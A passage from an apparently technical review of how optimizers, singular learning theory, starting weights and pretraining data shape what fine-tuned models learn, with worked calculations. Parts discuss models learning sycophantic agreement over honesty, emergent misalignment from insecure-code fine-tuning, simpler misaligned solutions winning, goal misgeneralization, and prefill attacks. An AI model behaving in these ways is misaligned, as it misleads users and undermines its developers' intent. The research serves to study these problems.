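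They also consider the objection that a change of architecture could do the same job. A linear model whose weights are squares, w = u², shows how close the two are. If g is the gradient with respect to w, gradient flow changes u at the rate −2u·g. The weight w then changes at the rate

dw/dt = 2u · (−2u·g) = −4w·g

An optimizer that multiplied each weight's gradient by 4w would follow the same path in the ordinary linear model, without the squares. Both descriptions predict the same solution, so attributing the preference for a few large weights to the architecture or to the optimizer is partly a choice of description. Pascanu and colleagues accept this objection but reply that some biases are easier to build into one than into the other.

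Another objection is that nobody knows which biases to build in, and that a system should learn them from data. They answer that training always has some bias, whether or not anyone chose it. That seems right, but it does not show that choosing an optimizer is a precise enough way to produce a particular behaviour. Their examples concern sparse weights and forgetting, which are properties of the network as a whole.

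### Fine-tuning with the same optimizer as pretraining

Liu, Wang and Zhang's *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) is the most informative swap experiment in language models because it changes the optimizer in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained two copies of GPT-2 small, with about 123 million weights, on eight billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned each copy with AdamW, Muon and SGD on three datasets covering mathematics, instruction following and code.

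For every combination, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates and saved the model at intervals. They measured learning by each saved model's loss on the new task, and forgetting by its loss on the original web text. They plotted both losses and kept the models that no other model from the same method beat on both. This lets a reader compare forgetting between models that have learned the new task equally well, rather than between a lightly trained model and a heavily trained one.

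On all three datasets, each pretrained model forgot least when it was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it, whether AdamW or Muon. Liu and colleagues call this optimizer-model consistency. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. The design is flawed because both pretraining runs used the same learning rate and the Muon model reached a slightly lower loss (2.974 against 3.010). This matters less than it would in a simple comparison of the two pretrained models, because each result compares fine-tuning methods that start from the same weights.

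They repeated the fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, using the mathematics data. AdamW, which Meta had used for pretraining, again gave the best trade-off. This shows that AdamW's advantage on models pretrained with it holds at a larger scale. The result does not confirm consistency by itself, because they did not test a comparable model pretrained with Muon, and AdamW might have done best on that model too.

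The same experiments changed the ranking of LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. Earlier work had found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and forgets less. Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they used only the learning rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. When they included lower rates, for every LoRA model they found a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The ranking depended on which settings were included, as it had in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

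Pretraining with different optimizers leaves measurable differences in the weights. The stable rank of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has a stable rank of 1.25, and one with two equal singular values has a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank of GPT-2's linear layers was 65.75 after pretraining with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. This difference is expected, because Muon's updates have nearly equal strength in every direction and add up to weights that are also spread over many directions.

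Liu and colleagues' explanation for the forgetting relies on the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. AdamW produced sparser inputs to the layers, with more of the total in a few coordinates. At the end of pretraining the gradient on web text is close to zero, so a small change ΔW to a layer raises the web-text loss mainly through the curvature of the loss. They approximate this rise, up to a constant factor, by

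½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input on web text and E is the average over that text. A change therefore does little damage if it barely alters the layer's outputs there.

Suppose a layer's input x has 100 coordinates and a Euclidean length of 1. The absolute values of its coordinates add up to 1 if only one is nonzero, and to 10 if they all equal 0.1. AdamW's updates resemble sign descent, which limits the size of each entry of the weight change ΔW to some c, so they can change an output by at most c on the sparse input and 10c on the dense one. Muon limits the largest singular value of ΔW, so the limit on its effect depends on the Euclidean length of x, which is 1 in both cases. AdamW's updates are therefore relatively safe for a model with sparse activations, which is the kind of model AdamW produces.

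Forgetting must also be weighed against how much each update helps on the new task. Liu and colleagues prove that matching the pretraining optimizer in this sense gives the least forgetting for a given amount of learning, up to a constant factor. The proof treats the fine-tuning loss as linear and assumes that each optimizer keeps the corresponding norm of the activations small, which they admit may be a strong assumption. It also predicts that close relatives of AdamW, such as sign descent, should suit models pretrained with AdamW.

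Using Muon at both stages did not always work better than using AdamW at both stages. The Muon model started with lower losses on all three fine-tuning datasets. After fine-tuning, its trade-off was clearly better on instruction following, slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspected that Muon memorizes examples before it has learned the patterns in them. To test this, they shuffled the tokens in about half the passages of a training text, so that a model could reproduce those passages only by memorizing them. After training models on this text, they gave each one 128 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it produced the next eight exactly.

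| Optimizer | Correct on normal text | Correct on shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Training with Muon led to the most memorization of shuffled text, and training with SGD led to the most memorization of normal text, which fits the suspicion. But the training losses differ widely, so the models were not at comparable stages of training. The test passages also came from the training data, so the scores measure what each model could reproduce, not how well it handled new text.

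### When these results would carry over to values

Most of these experiments measured which feature a network uses, whether it extends a rule, or how much it forgets. A value could behave the same way, but the conditions this would need differ between experiments.

The results on misleading cues would apply to values only if two values competed as the digit and the pixel did. In the divisor problems, honesty and agreement both predict the correct reply, so learning either one removes the error that would have trained the other. Which one gains from a change of optimizer would then depend on how strong each already is in the pretrained model. A brighter pixel reversed the ranking of SGD and Muon, and a different pretrained model might reverse their ranking for honesty and agreement. It would therefore be surprising if one optimizer favoured honesty in general, even if every individual comparison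 found a large effect.

The routing result would apply if a model could handle a value either through one shared component or through separate components for each kind of situation. In that experiment, SGD favoured the shared rule because the training data included all seven sources and all seven outputs, and each combination strengthened the shared rule. Fine-tuning on divisors alone doesn't favour a general rule of honesty over a rule about divisors in this way. The experiment is more relevant to developers who train the same value on many kinds of situations at once, though SGD's failures in more realistic transformers are a reason for doubt even then.

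Forgetting matters for values that a model already has, such as refusing to help with a crime. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that fine-tuning on new material with the original optimizer would disturb these values less than a different one would, if loss on web text is a good guide to them. It may be a poor guide, because few tokens may depend on such a value. If only one token in 10,000 did and the loss on those tokens rose by 1, the average loss would rise by 0.0001, a tenth of the smallest difference that Liu and colleagues counted as an improvement when they drew their curves. Developers also usually teach refusals after pretraining, sometimes in several stages, so it is unclear which earlier optimizer the new one should match.

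An optimizer that reduces forgetting might not limit how far a new value spreads. Fine-tuning on insecure code could make a model broadly harmful by damaging its earlier training or by strengthening a harmful pattern it had learned from pretraining text. Preserving what the model already knows would help in the first case, but in the second it could preserve the harmful pattern.

Researchers could use the divisor problems to compare AdamW and Muon directly. They could start both optimizers from the same pretrained weights, tune each on held-out problems in which the user is right, and compare models with equal loss on those problems. They would then measure the share of wrong answers that each model confirms, on divisors and on other subjects. Each optimizer would need many runs, because Azarbal and colleagues found that the strength of sycophancy varied widely between repeated runs of the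 same training. The comparison should also include models pretrained with each optimizer, since otherwise an advantage for AdamW could come from a match with the starting weights rather than a tendency to produce honest models.

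## Singular learning theory: complexity measured by the shape of the loss

Whether honesty or agreement counts as simpler can depend on the language one uses to describe them. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, avoids this dependence by counting a solution as simple if its weights have a lot of room to vary before the loss rises. The main theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner, which has no optimizer, and researchers disagree about what these theorems imply for trained networks.

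### Singular models and the learning coefficient

In a regular statistical model, each setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions. A model that lacks either property is singular, and neural networks lack both. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. If the weights out of the unit are zero, the weights into it have no effect.

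To measure this freedom, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant, sometimes with an extra factor that depends on log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Halving ε divides the volume by roughly 2^λ, so Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify weights that are half again closer to the optimum. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular model can have a much smaller λ.

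The losses w1² + w2² and w1²·w2², with both weights between −1 and 1, have different values of λ. For the first, the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For the second, they form a cross around the two axes, with area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 with a logarithmic factor. (All logarithms are natural.) The table shows how much of the square each region fills.

| Tolerance ε | w1² + w2² | w1²·w2² |
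|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

A large network has many separate low-loss regions, so researchers use the local learning coefficient, which counts only the weights near one solution w*. To estimate it, they start at w* and take many small gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

nβ·[average of L(w) − L(w*)]

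where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the walk avoids high loss. If wandering away from w* barely raises the loss, the estimate is low.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior distribution over weights, φ(w), much like the distribution that initializes a new network. After n examples, it multiplies the density at each w by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss on those examples. The probability of a region U is then proportional to

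Z(U) = ∫ over U of e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

and the free energy of the region is F = −log Z(U), so a lower F means a higher probability. Watanabe's central result is the approximation

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The second term arises because the exponential heavily penalizes weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The weights that still count fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The approximation leaves out a term in log log n and a constant, which includes the effect of the prior.

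Suppose solution A has a loss lower by 0.001 per example than solution B, but a λ higher by 5. Then

F(A) − F(B) ≈ −0.001n + 5 log n

At n = 10,000, the difference is −10 + 46 = 36, which makes B about 4 × 10^15 times as probable as A. At n = 100,000, it is −100 + 57.6 = −42.4, which makes A about 3 × 10^18 times as probable as B. The two are equally probable when n/log n = 5,000, or near n = 54,500. The switch is abrupt, with A nearly 100 times as probable as B only 5,000 examples later. The crossover point is less certain, since a difference of 10 in either direction in the omitted constants would move it to about 43,400 or 65,400.

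### Ties, and how the theory divides the credit

When two solutions fit the training data equally well and differ only on new cases, the loss terms cancel and λ determines which is more probable. If agreement's λ were 1 lower than honesty's on the divisor problems, agreement would be about 1,000 times as probable as honesty after 1,000 examples and 10,000 times as probable after 10,000. More data of the same kind would therefore further favor agreement.

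λ depends on architecture and data together, because the loss at each setting of the weights depends on both. Consider the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 when the correct output is always 0. If the two inputs vary independently around zero with equal variance, the loss is proportional to w1² + w2². If they are always equal, it is proportional to (w1 + w2)², and the low-loss weights form a strip. Training u with w = u², as in the earlier comparison of optimizers, changes the architecture instead. The four combinations give these values of λ:

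| | Independent inputs | Equal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training w directly | 1 | 1/2 |
| Training u, with w = u² | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either change halves λ, but making both has no further effect, so here too the credit has no fixed division.

The free energy depends on the training objective through the loss and on the prior through the constant term. It does not depend on the optimizer. The prior matters less relative to the other terms as n grows, but it could still decide the outcome of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples if it strongly favours weights close to the pretrained ones.

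### From the Bayesian learner to SGD

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relationship between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as an open problem. One possible link is a tempered posterior, which multiplies the exponent −nL by a constant and so makes the learner more or less sensitive to the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD would eventually sample from a tempered posterior. The steps and batches must be small, and the gradient noise must be equally strong in every direction and vary little across parameter space.

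Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, drop the requirement that the loss be shaped like a simple bowl around each minimum, which an earlier derivation had needed. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material. The local learning coefficient describes how much low-loss space surrounds the weights, and a second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD spreads into it. After t steps, the weights have moved a distance proportional to

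t^(d_s/2λ)

An ordinary random walk has an exponent of 1/2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that in the long run, at small learning rates, d_s is at most λ, so the exponent cannot exceed 1/2. The exponent was between 0.32 and 0.49 in three small language models that they continued to train, and at most 0.004 in three image classifiers.

If the process settles into a steady state, the probability density of the weights in a region is proportional to e^(−γL(w)/D), where γ scales the gradient and D depends on λ/d_s. This is a tempered posterior in which D acts as a temperature. It also accounts for how easily SGD can reach different regions. SGD ends up in some regions more often than the Bayesian posterior would predict because it cannot readily reach others.

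To test this, they trained many copies of a small network on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared them with samples from an approximate posterior. SGD solutions fell into one cluster more often than the posterior samples did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009, where 0 is a perfect match. Part of this agreement may come from tuning, because they chose the length scale in D by checking how well different values fitted.

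The derivation assumes large batches, whereas the simpler argument for a tempered posterior assumes small ones. The derivation also requires λ to be roughly constant across the region, so it does not directly give the relative odds of two solutions with different λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory does not explicitly cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which can have several spectral dimensions in one run. Language models are usually trained with such optimizers. Direct comparisons of SGD with random sampling have found close agreement in some settings and large gaps in others.

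### Doubts about what λ explains

Joar Skalse, who worked on the comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling, does not see that gap as the main problem. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse objects that a low λ need not mean a simple function. The example is a learner with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ1·x⁴ + θ2θ3·x³ + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

and has seen one data point, (1, 1). The natural guess is f(x) = 1, but according to Skalse the solution with the lowest λ is f(x) = x⁴, because it leaves more parameters free.

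The calculation does not quite support this. On that single point, every solution has λ = 1/2, because changing θ1 always changes the error. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, each of the solutions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ has λ = 5/2, and only the logarithmic factor favours x⁴. The general objection still holds, though. Daniel Murfet, a leading proponent of the theory, accepted in a reply to Skalse that one could build a learner in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ. He explained that λ measures how much information it takes to refine weights that are almost right, which differs from the length of the shortest program for a function.

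Skalse also argued that the theory leaves out the parameter-function map, and so cannot explain inductive bias. Patrick Foré replied, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, that λ takes the map into account, and that this explains the result in the polynomial example. Both have a point, because λ does depend on the map, but the general theorems do not identify which functions have a low λ in a transformer. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how very large models can generalize, but does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Both his critics and his defenders in that discussion expected λ and ordinary simplicity to be correlated in real networks.

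Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The free energy formula is exact only as n goes to infinity with network size fixed, and real networks may have too many parameters to ever get near this limit. A tiny departure from an exact singularity also changes the limit. Take the loss w1² + 0.0001·w2², again with weights between −1 and 1. At tolerances well above 0.0001, w2 is effectively free and λ appears to be 1/2. At much smaller tolerances, the region is an ellipse and λ is 1. The same solution would thus have a different complexity for a learner with 1,000 examples than for one with a million.

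Vaintrob gives the example of approximating a weight matrix by a product of smaller ones. In real networks the singular values of such matrices shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and negligible ones, so the theory wrongly predicts how the free energy grows, even for a Bayesian learner. Vaintrob still values the experiments, and would describe them as thermodynamics-style measurements. On this view, an estimated λ can be informative even where Watanabe's formula fails.

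A commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* doubted that SGD is drawn to singular points. They could see why SGD would end up in broad basins, but saw no mechanism that would attract it to the places where several basins cross. The loss w1²·w2² has such a crossing at (0, 0). In that example, whether SGD ends up at the crossing doesn't affect the model's behaviour, because every point on the two axes gives the same function. It matters only when models from different parts of the low-loss region behave differently on new cases.

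### How a simpler wrong solution could win

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the trade between accuracy and complexity to alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. They consider training data that specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that it alone has the lowest possible loss. A Bayesian learner will still prefer a simpler, misaligned solution as long as

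n/log n < Δλ/ΔL

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the intended solution and ΔL is its advantage in loss. They expect Δλ to be large because human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, while a shortcut can comply with most of the examples.

The divisor problems can illustrate the inequality. If users propose a wrong answer in one example out of 1,000, and an agreeable model's loss on such an example is higher by 1 than an honest model's, their average losses differ by 0.001. If the honest model's λ is higher by 5, the agreeable model is favored until about 54,500 examples, of which about 55 contain a wrong proposal. If one example in ten contains a wrong proposal, the honest model is favored after about 280 examples, of which 28 contain a wrong proposal. The number of examples that separate the two values therefore matters far more than the size of the dataset. These figures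 are rough, since changing the mixture of data would also change λ.

The same inequality suggests that the problem is more serious in fine-tuning than in pretraining. With 6,000 examples, an advantage of 5 in λ outweighs a loss difference of up to 0.007 per example. With ten billion examples, it outweighs a difference of only about 10^−8 per example.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not estimate λ for an aligned and a misaligned model. A pretrained network that already represents honesty well might need very little extra precision to act honestly. Their evidence that SGD behaves like the Bayesian learner comes from small transformers that learned to fit lines to data in the prompt. Training first approached a solution with a lower λ and later moved to one with a higher λ, as the theory predicts. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalized and the more complex one memorized,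 so a preference for low λ helped.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to learning from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the current policy's reward. The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the optimal policy would from the same start. This holds, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. The theory then predicts a sequence of policies in which regret falls and λ rises.

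They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main experiment the cheese was at a random position in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. A convolutional network chose the moves, and each step of delay reduced the reward by 2%. Across 25 runs with different random seeds, training passed through three phases, with abrupt changes between them.

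| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, and takes the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Estimates of λ rose sharply at each transition, as predicted. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced both transitions most often. When each step of delay reduced the reward by only 1%, phase 2 arrived later, and in some settings the policy skipped it. This fits the formula, in which a smaller difference in regret postpones the switch, although weaker rewards for speed would also slow gradient learning for more ordinary reasons.

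The mouse's preference for the corner is the closest thing to a value in this experiment. A developer who stopped training in phase 2 would have an agent that pursues the corner when the intended goal was the cheese. In earlier work with the same kind of environment, the cheese was always in the corner during training, so both goals fit the training data equally well, and agents kept going to the corner after the cheese moved. A lower λ for "go to the corner" could explain this, but so could other kinds of simplicity bias. Elliott and colleagues say that the precise relationship between their Bayesian learner and SGD remains open, and their measurements do not show that low complexity kept the policy in its earlier phases.

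### Choosing data to select an algorithm

Patterning changes the training data in order to change λ, rather than only observing it. Wang and Murfet used transformers that judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. Their training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")(", so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. A model's score on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, since models that check nesting score close to 1 and models that count score close to 0.

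The method relies on susceptibilities, which estimate how much λ at a given solution would change if a training example had slightly more weight. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each solution and a column for each example, the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in λ is

change in data = χ⁺ · (desired change in λ)

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. In simple cases this means adding examples that raise λ for the unwanted rule much more than for the wanted one. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two useful types of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal counts and spend most of their length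 with more closing than opening brackets, and should make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject both types, so the added examples do not directly reveal which rule is intended.

They then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

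The first change worked as intended: it raised λ in models that check nesting, left it almost unchanged in models that count, and led all 100 new models to count. The second change also moved accuracy in the desired direction, but it lowered λ for both rules, and much more for nesting, when it was meant to raise λ for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their linear approximation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, was no longer accurate. In both cases the gap in λ still changed in the intended direction, which supports the theory. But the added sequences may also have changed which rule received the stronger gradient early in training, and the experiment does not separate that explanation from an effect of λ.

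In a second experiment, they reweighted the training text of a two-layer language model with three million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Giving zero weight to the tokens that most engaged the circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming, and giving those tokens four times the usual weight made it form sooner. This shows control over a skill in a very small model, and none of the results in these studies concern values in a large language model.

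Patterning would be most useful for values if developers could use it to favour honesty over agreement by training on examples where both give the same reply. They would then not have to anticipate the situations in which the two conflict. The bracket experiment did not avoid the need for such cases, because Wang and Murfet needed models that had already learned each rule, and they identified those models by testing them on the omitted sequences. Developers who had such a test for honesty could train on its examples directly.

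## What a model inherits from its starting weights and pretraining data

Fine-tuning starts from weights already shaped by the pretraining data, the architecture and the pretraining optimizer. An experimenter who looks only at fine-tuning can easily mistake the effects of pretraining for a bias of the architecture or the fine-tuning optimizer.

The linear model with the single example 2·w1 + w2 = 1 shows how large the inherited part can be. Suppose an earlier round of training teaches the model to output p for the input (0, 1). Gradient descent from zero then reaches the weights (0, p). Fine-tuning on the input (2, 1) with output 1 moves the weights along (2, 1) until they fit, and the prediction for (0, 1) becomes

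0.8p + 0.2

If p is 0, the prediction is 0.20, the same as without pretraining. If p is 0.6, the prediction is 0.68, and if p is −0.6, the prediction is −0.28. The architecture, optimizer and fine-tuning data are the same in all three cases. By comparison, switching from gradient descent to sign descent only raised the prediction from 0.20 to 0.33.

A pretraining setting can have a similar delayed effect in language models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. For a model with one billion weights and a long pretraining run, the usual strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. They measured how well models learned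 new tasks, so their result does not show that weight decay favours some trained values over others. The choice of pretraining optimizer can also affect how much a model later forgets.

### Can starting weights replace an architecture?

Bencomo and colleagues tested whether good starting weights could give different architectures the same inductive bias. They used meta-training, which searches for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. Their method takes one gradient step on a few examples of a task, measures the loss on other examples of that task, and adjusts the starting weights θ and the step sizes α to reduce this second loss:

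minimize the average over tasks of L_test(θ − α·∇L_train(θ))

Researchers meta-trained 430 models from four families: multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights for up to 200 steps.

In one task, a network had to infer a rule about objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern. After five examples, networks that started from random weights reached 63.5% to 73.4% accuracy, depending on their architecture and how the objects were encoded. Networks that started from meta-trained weights reached 82.3% to 85.8%, so most of the difference between architectures and encodings disappeared.

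In another task, the networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after five examples of each. The table gives their accuracy on alphabets held out from meta-training.

| Architecture | Random weights | Meta-trained on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
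| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-training on all the alphabets cut the transformer's gap with the convolutional network from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM stayed almost 70 points behind. When meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, the transformer trailed by 34 points. Architecture therefore mattered more when the new tasks were less like the meta-training tasks.

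The clearest failure came from modular arithmetic, where a network had to learn the remainder after division by some number. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested on divisors from 21 to 40. The mean squared error was below 0.3 for the training divisors and above 50 for the new ones, for every architecture. Even when the examples covered every number in the range, the meta-trained networks did worse than the same architectures after ten ordinary training steps from random weights. One LSTM kept producing curves that suited small divisors, although its examples clearly showed a different pattern.

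Starting weights can therefore give a model a strong bias that helps on familiar tasks and hurts on distant ones. But the optimizer may cause part of this effect, because the method also learned a step size for each weight. LLM pretraining also does not directly optimize for quick learning, so pretrained weights may have a weaker bias of this kind.

### How long training takes to forget its start

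If training eventually erases the influence of the starting weights, their bias matters only for short runs. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by multiplying the random starting weights of convolutional networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared test accuracy across the factors.

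With SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every setting fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Accuracy varied across scales by 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Extending the SGD runs from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 made almost no difference.

A model with two weights and output u·v·x shows why longer training need not help. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product u·v. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −g·v and v at the rate −g·u, so

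d(u² − v²)/dt = −2g·u·v + 2g·u·v = 0

The difference u² − v² keeps its starting value however long training runs, unless weight decay or the optimizer changes it. Weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam generally do not preserve it, because they rescale the two updates separately. SGD with small steps changes it only slowly.

Das and colleagues propose a separate clock for each of these mechanisms, where η is the learning rate at each step, B the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay:

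| Mechanism | Amount of forgetting grows with |
|---|---|
| Random batches in SGD | (sum of η²) / B |
| Weight decay | λ × (sum of η) |
| Adaptive optimizer | sum of η |

The clocks explain why longer training failed, since 5,000 passes at a low learning rate raised the first quantity only to about 0.01. With a higher learning rate and weight decay of 0.001, the second quantity reached 0.94 and the spread was still 17.4 points. Raising weight decay to 0.005 increased the second quantity to 4.7 and cut the spread to less than one point. A well-tuned SGD recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy. SGD and Adam therefore differ less in what they can forget than the first comparison suggests.

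Fine-tuning probably erases much less of the starting weights' influence. If a developer trains once through 6,000 examples with AdamW, in batches of 32 and at a learning rate of 0.00001, the sum of η is about 0.002, compared with roughly 90 in the Adam runs on photographs. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the networks and the scale of their weights differ, but the gap is very large. With LoRA, weight decay instead pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights, because it shrinks the trained addition BA.

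Training can erase the scale of the starting weights without erasing everything else about them. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random text to untrained transformers with 1.2 billion weights. With one random seed, the network predicted the same token for 6.35% of the longest sequences, and with another seed it predicted a different token for 10.2%. An even spread over the vocabulary would give each token about 0.002%. Li and colleagues report that traces of these preferences survive extensive training and can be used to distinguish models that differ only in their seed. These traces could still be far too weak to change how a model treats its users.

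### Pretraining data and the step from training loss to test loss

Pretraining data have a much larger lasting effect than the random start in some comparisons. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to study how loss on ordinary text translates into loss on test questions. For models trained on the same data, the two losses fall along a curve of the form

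L_test ≈ K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that training on those data could reach, and K and κ describe the shape of the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the models moved to a new curve.

The results shifted a lot when the pretraining data changed, but only slightly when the architecture changed from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The table compares models with about 420 million weights after training on roughly eight billion tokens. Each cell gives the average loss on ordinary text, then on the test questions.

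| Pretraining data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 / 3.88 | 3.58 / 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 / 4.75 | 3.58 / 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts (mixed sources) | 3.41 / 4.70 | 3.41 / 4.68 |

Changing the architecture moved the average test loss by at most 0.16, while changing the data moved it by as much as 0.87. Architectures differed more on some individual tests, such as by 0.46 on one set of science questions. The Pile models had the lowest loss on ordinary text but did much worse on the test questions than the FineWeb-Edu models, so low pretraining loss alone does not ensure good test performance.

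The optimizer comparison was narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the learning rate between 0.0003 and 0.003, weight decay between 0.033 and 0.1, and the learning-rate schedule between two common choices. None of these changes noticeably moved the curve. They also tried plain Adam but left out those runs because they generally did not converge. The results therefore cover only settings of AdamW, not SGD or Muon. The highest weight decay they tested was 0.1, which is where the benefits that Han and colleagues found begin.

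More importantly, the outcome measured was the loss on correct answers before any fine-tuning. Two models can have the same loss and still extend a fine-tuned rule differently, as the 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds did. The result supports the view that data explains test loss better than architecture does, but it doesn't show which matters more for values.

### Different checkpoints of one run

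Checkpoints from a single pretraining run can generalize in opposite ways. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3, a family of open models. In one test, the model saw arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a problem whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-weight model solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

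Fine-tuning on insecure code had similarly unstable effects. The change in the probability of misaligned answers switched repeatedly between positive and negative across checkpoints. Some of these switches may be due to chance, because emergent misalignment varies between repeated runs.

Architecture alone can't explain this, because all the checkpoints have the same architecture. The composition of the pretraining mixture and the content of the fine-tuning set can't explain it either. The fine-tuning examples were identical, and the pretraining documents came in random order from one mixture. Between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens, the model saw less than 1% more text of the same general kind, yet its answers to the arithmetic problems reversed completely.

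A more detailed explanation based on data could still be right. The researchers suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity, and that the documents in each stretch of pretraining determine which one prevails. In a small test, they continued pretraining on documents chosen to favour one or the other, and the model's behaviour on the arithmetic problems settled in the intended direction. Ordinary optimizer noise is unlikely to have caused the swings, because a single update barely changed the behaviour and averaging five checkpoints did not remove them.

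The choice of checkpoint also affected safety training. The researchers picked one checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and another at 4.9 trillion that had done badly. After the same fine-tuning, the first scored 53% and the second 21% on resistance to attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. But a checkpoint that generalizes well on one task may not do so on another. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43.

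### What pretraining text about AI does to later behaviour

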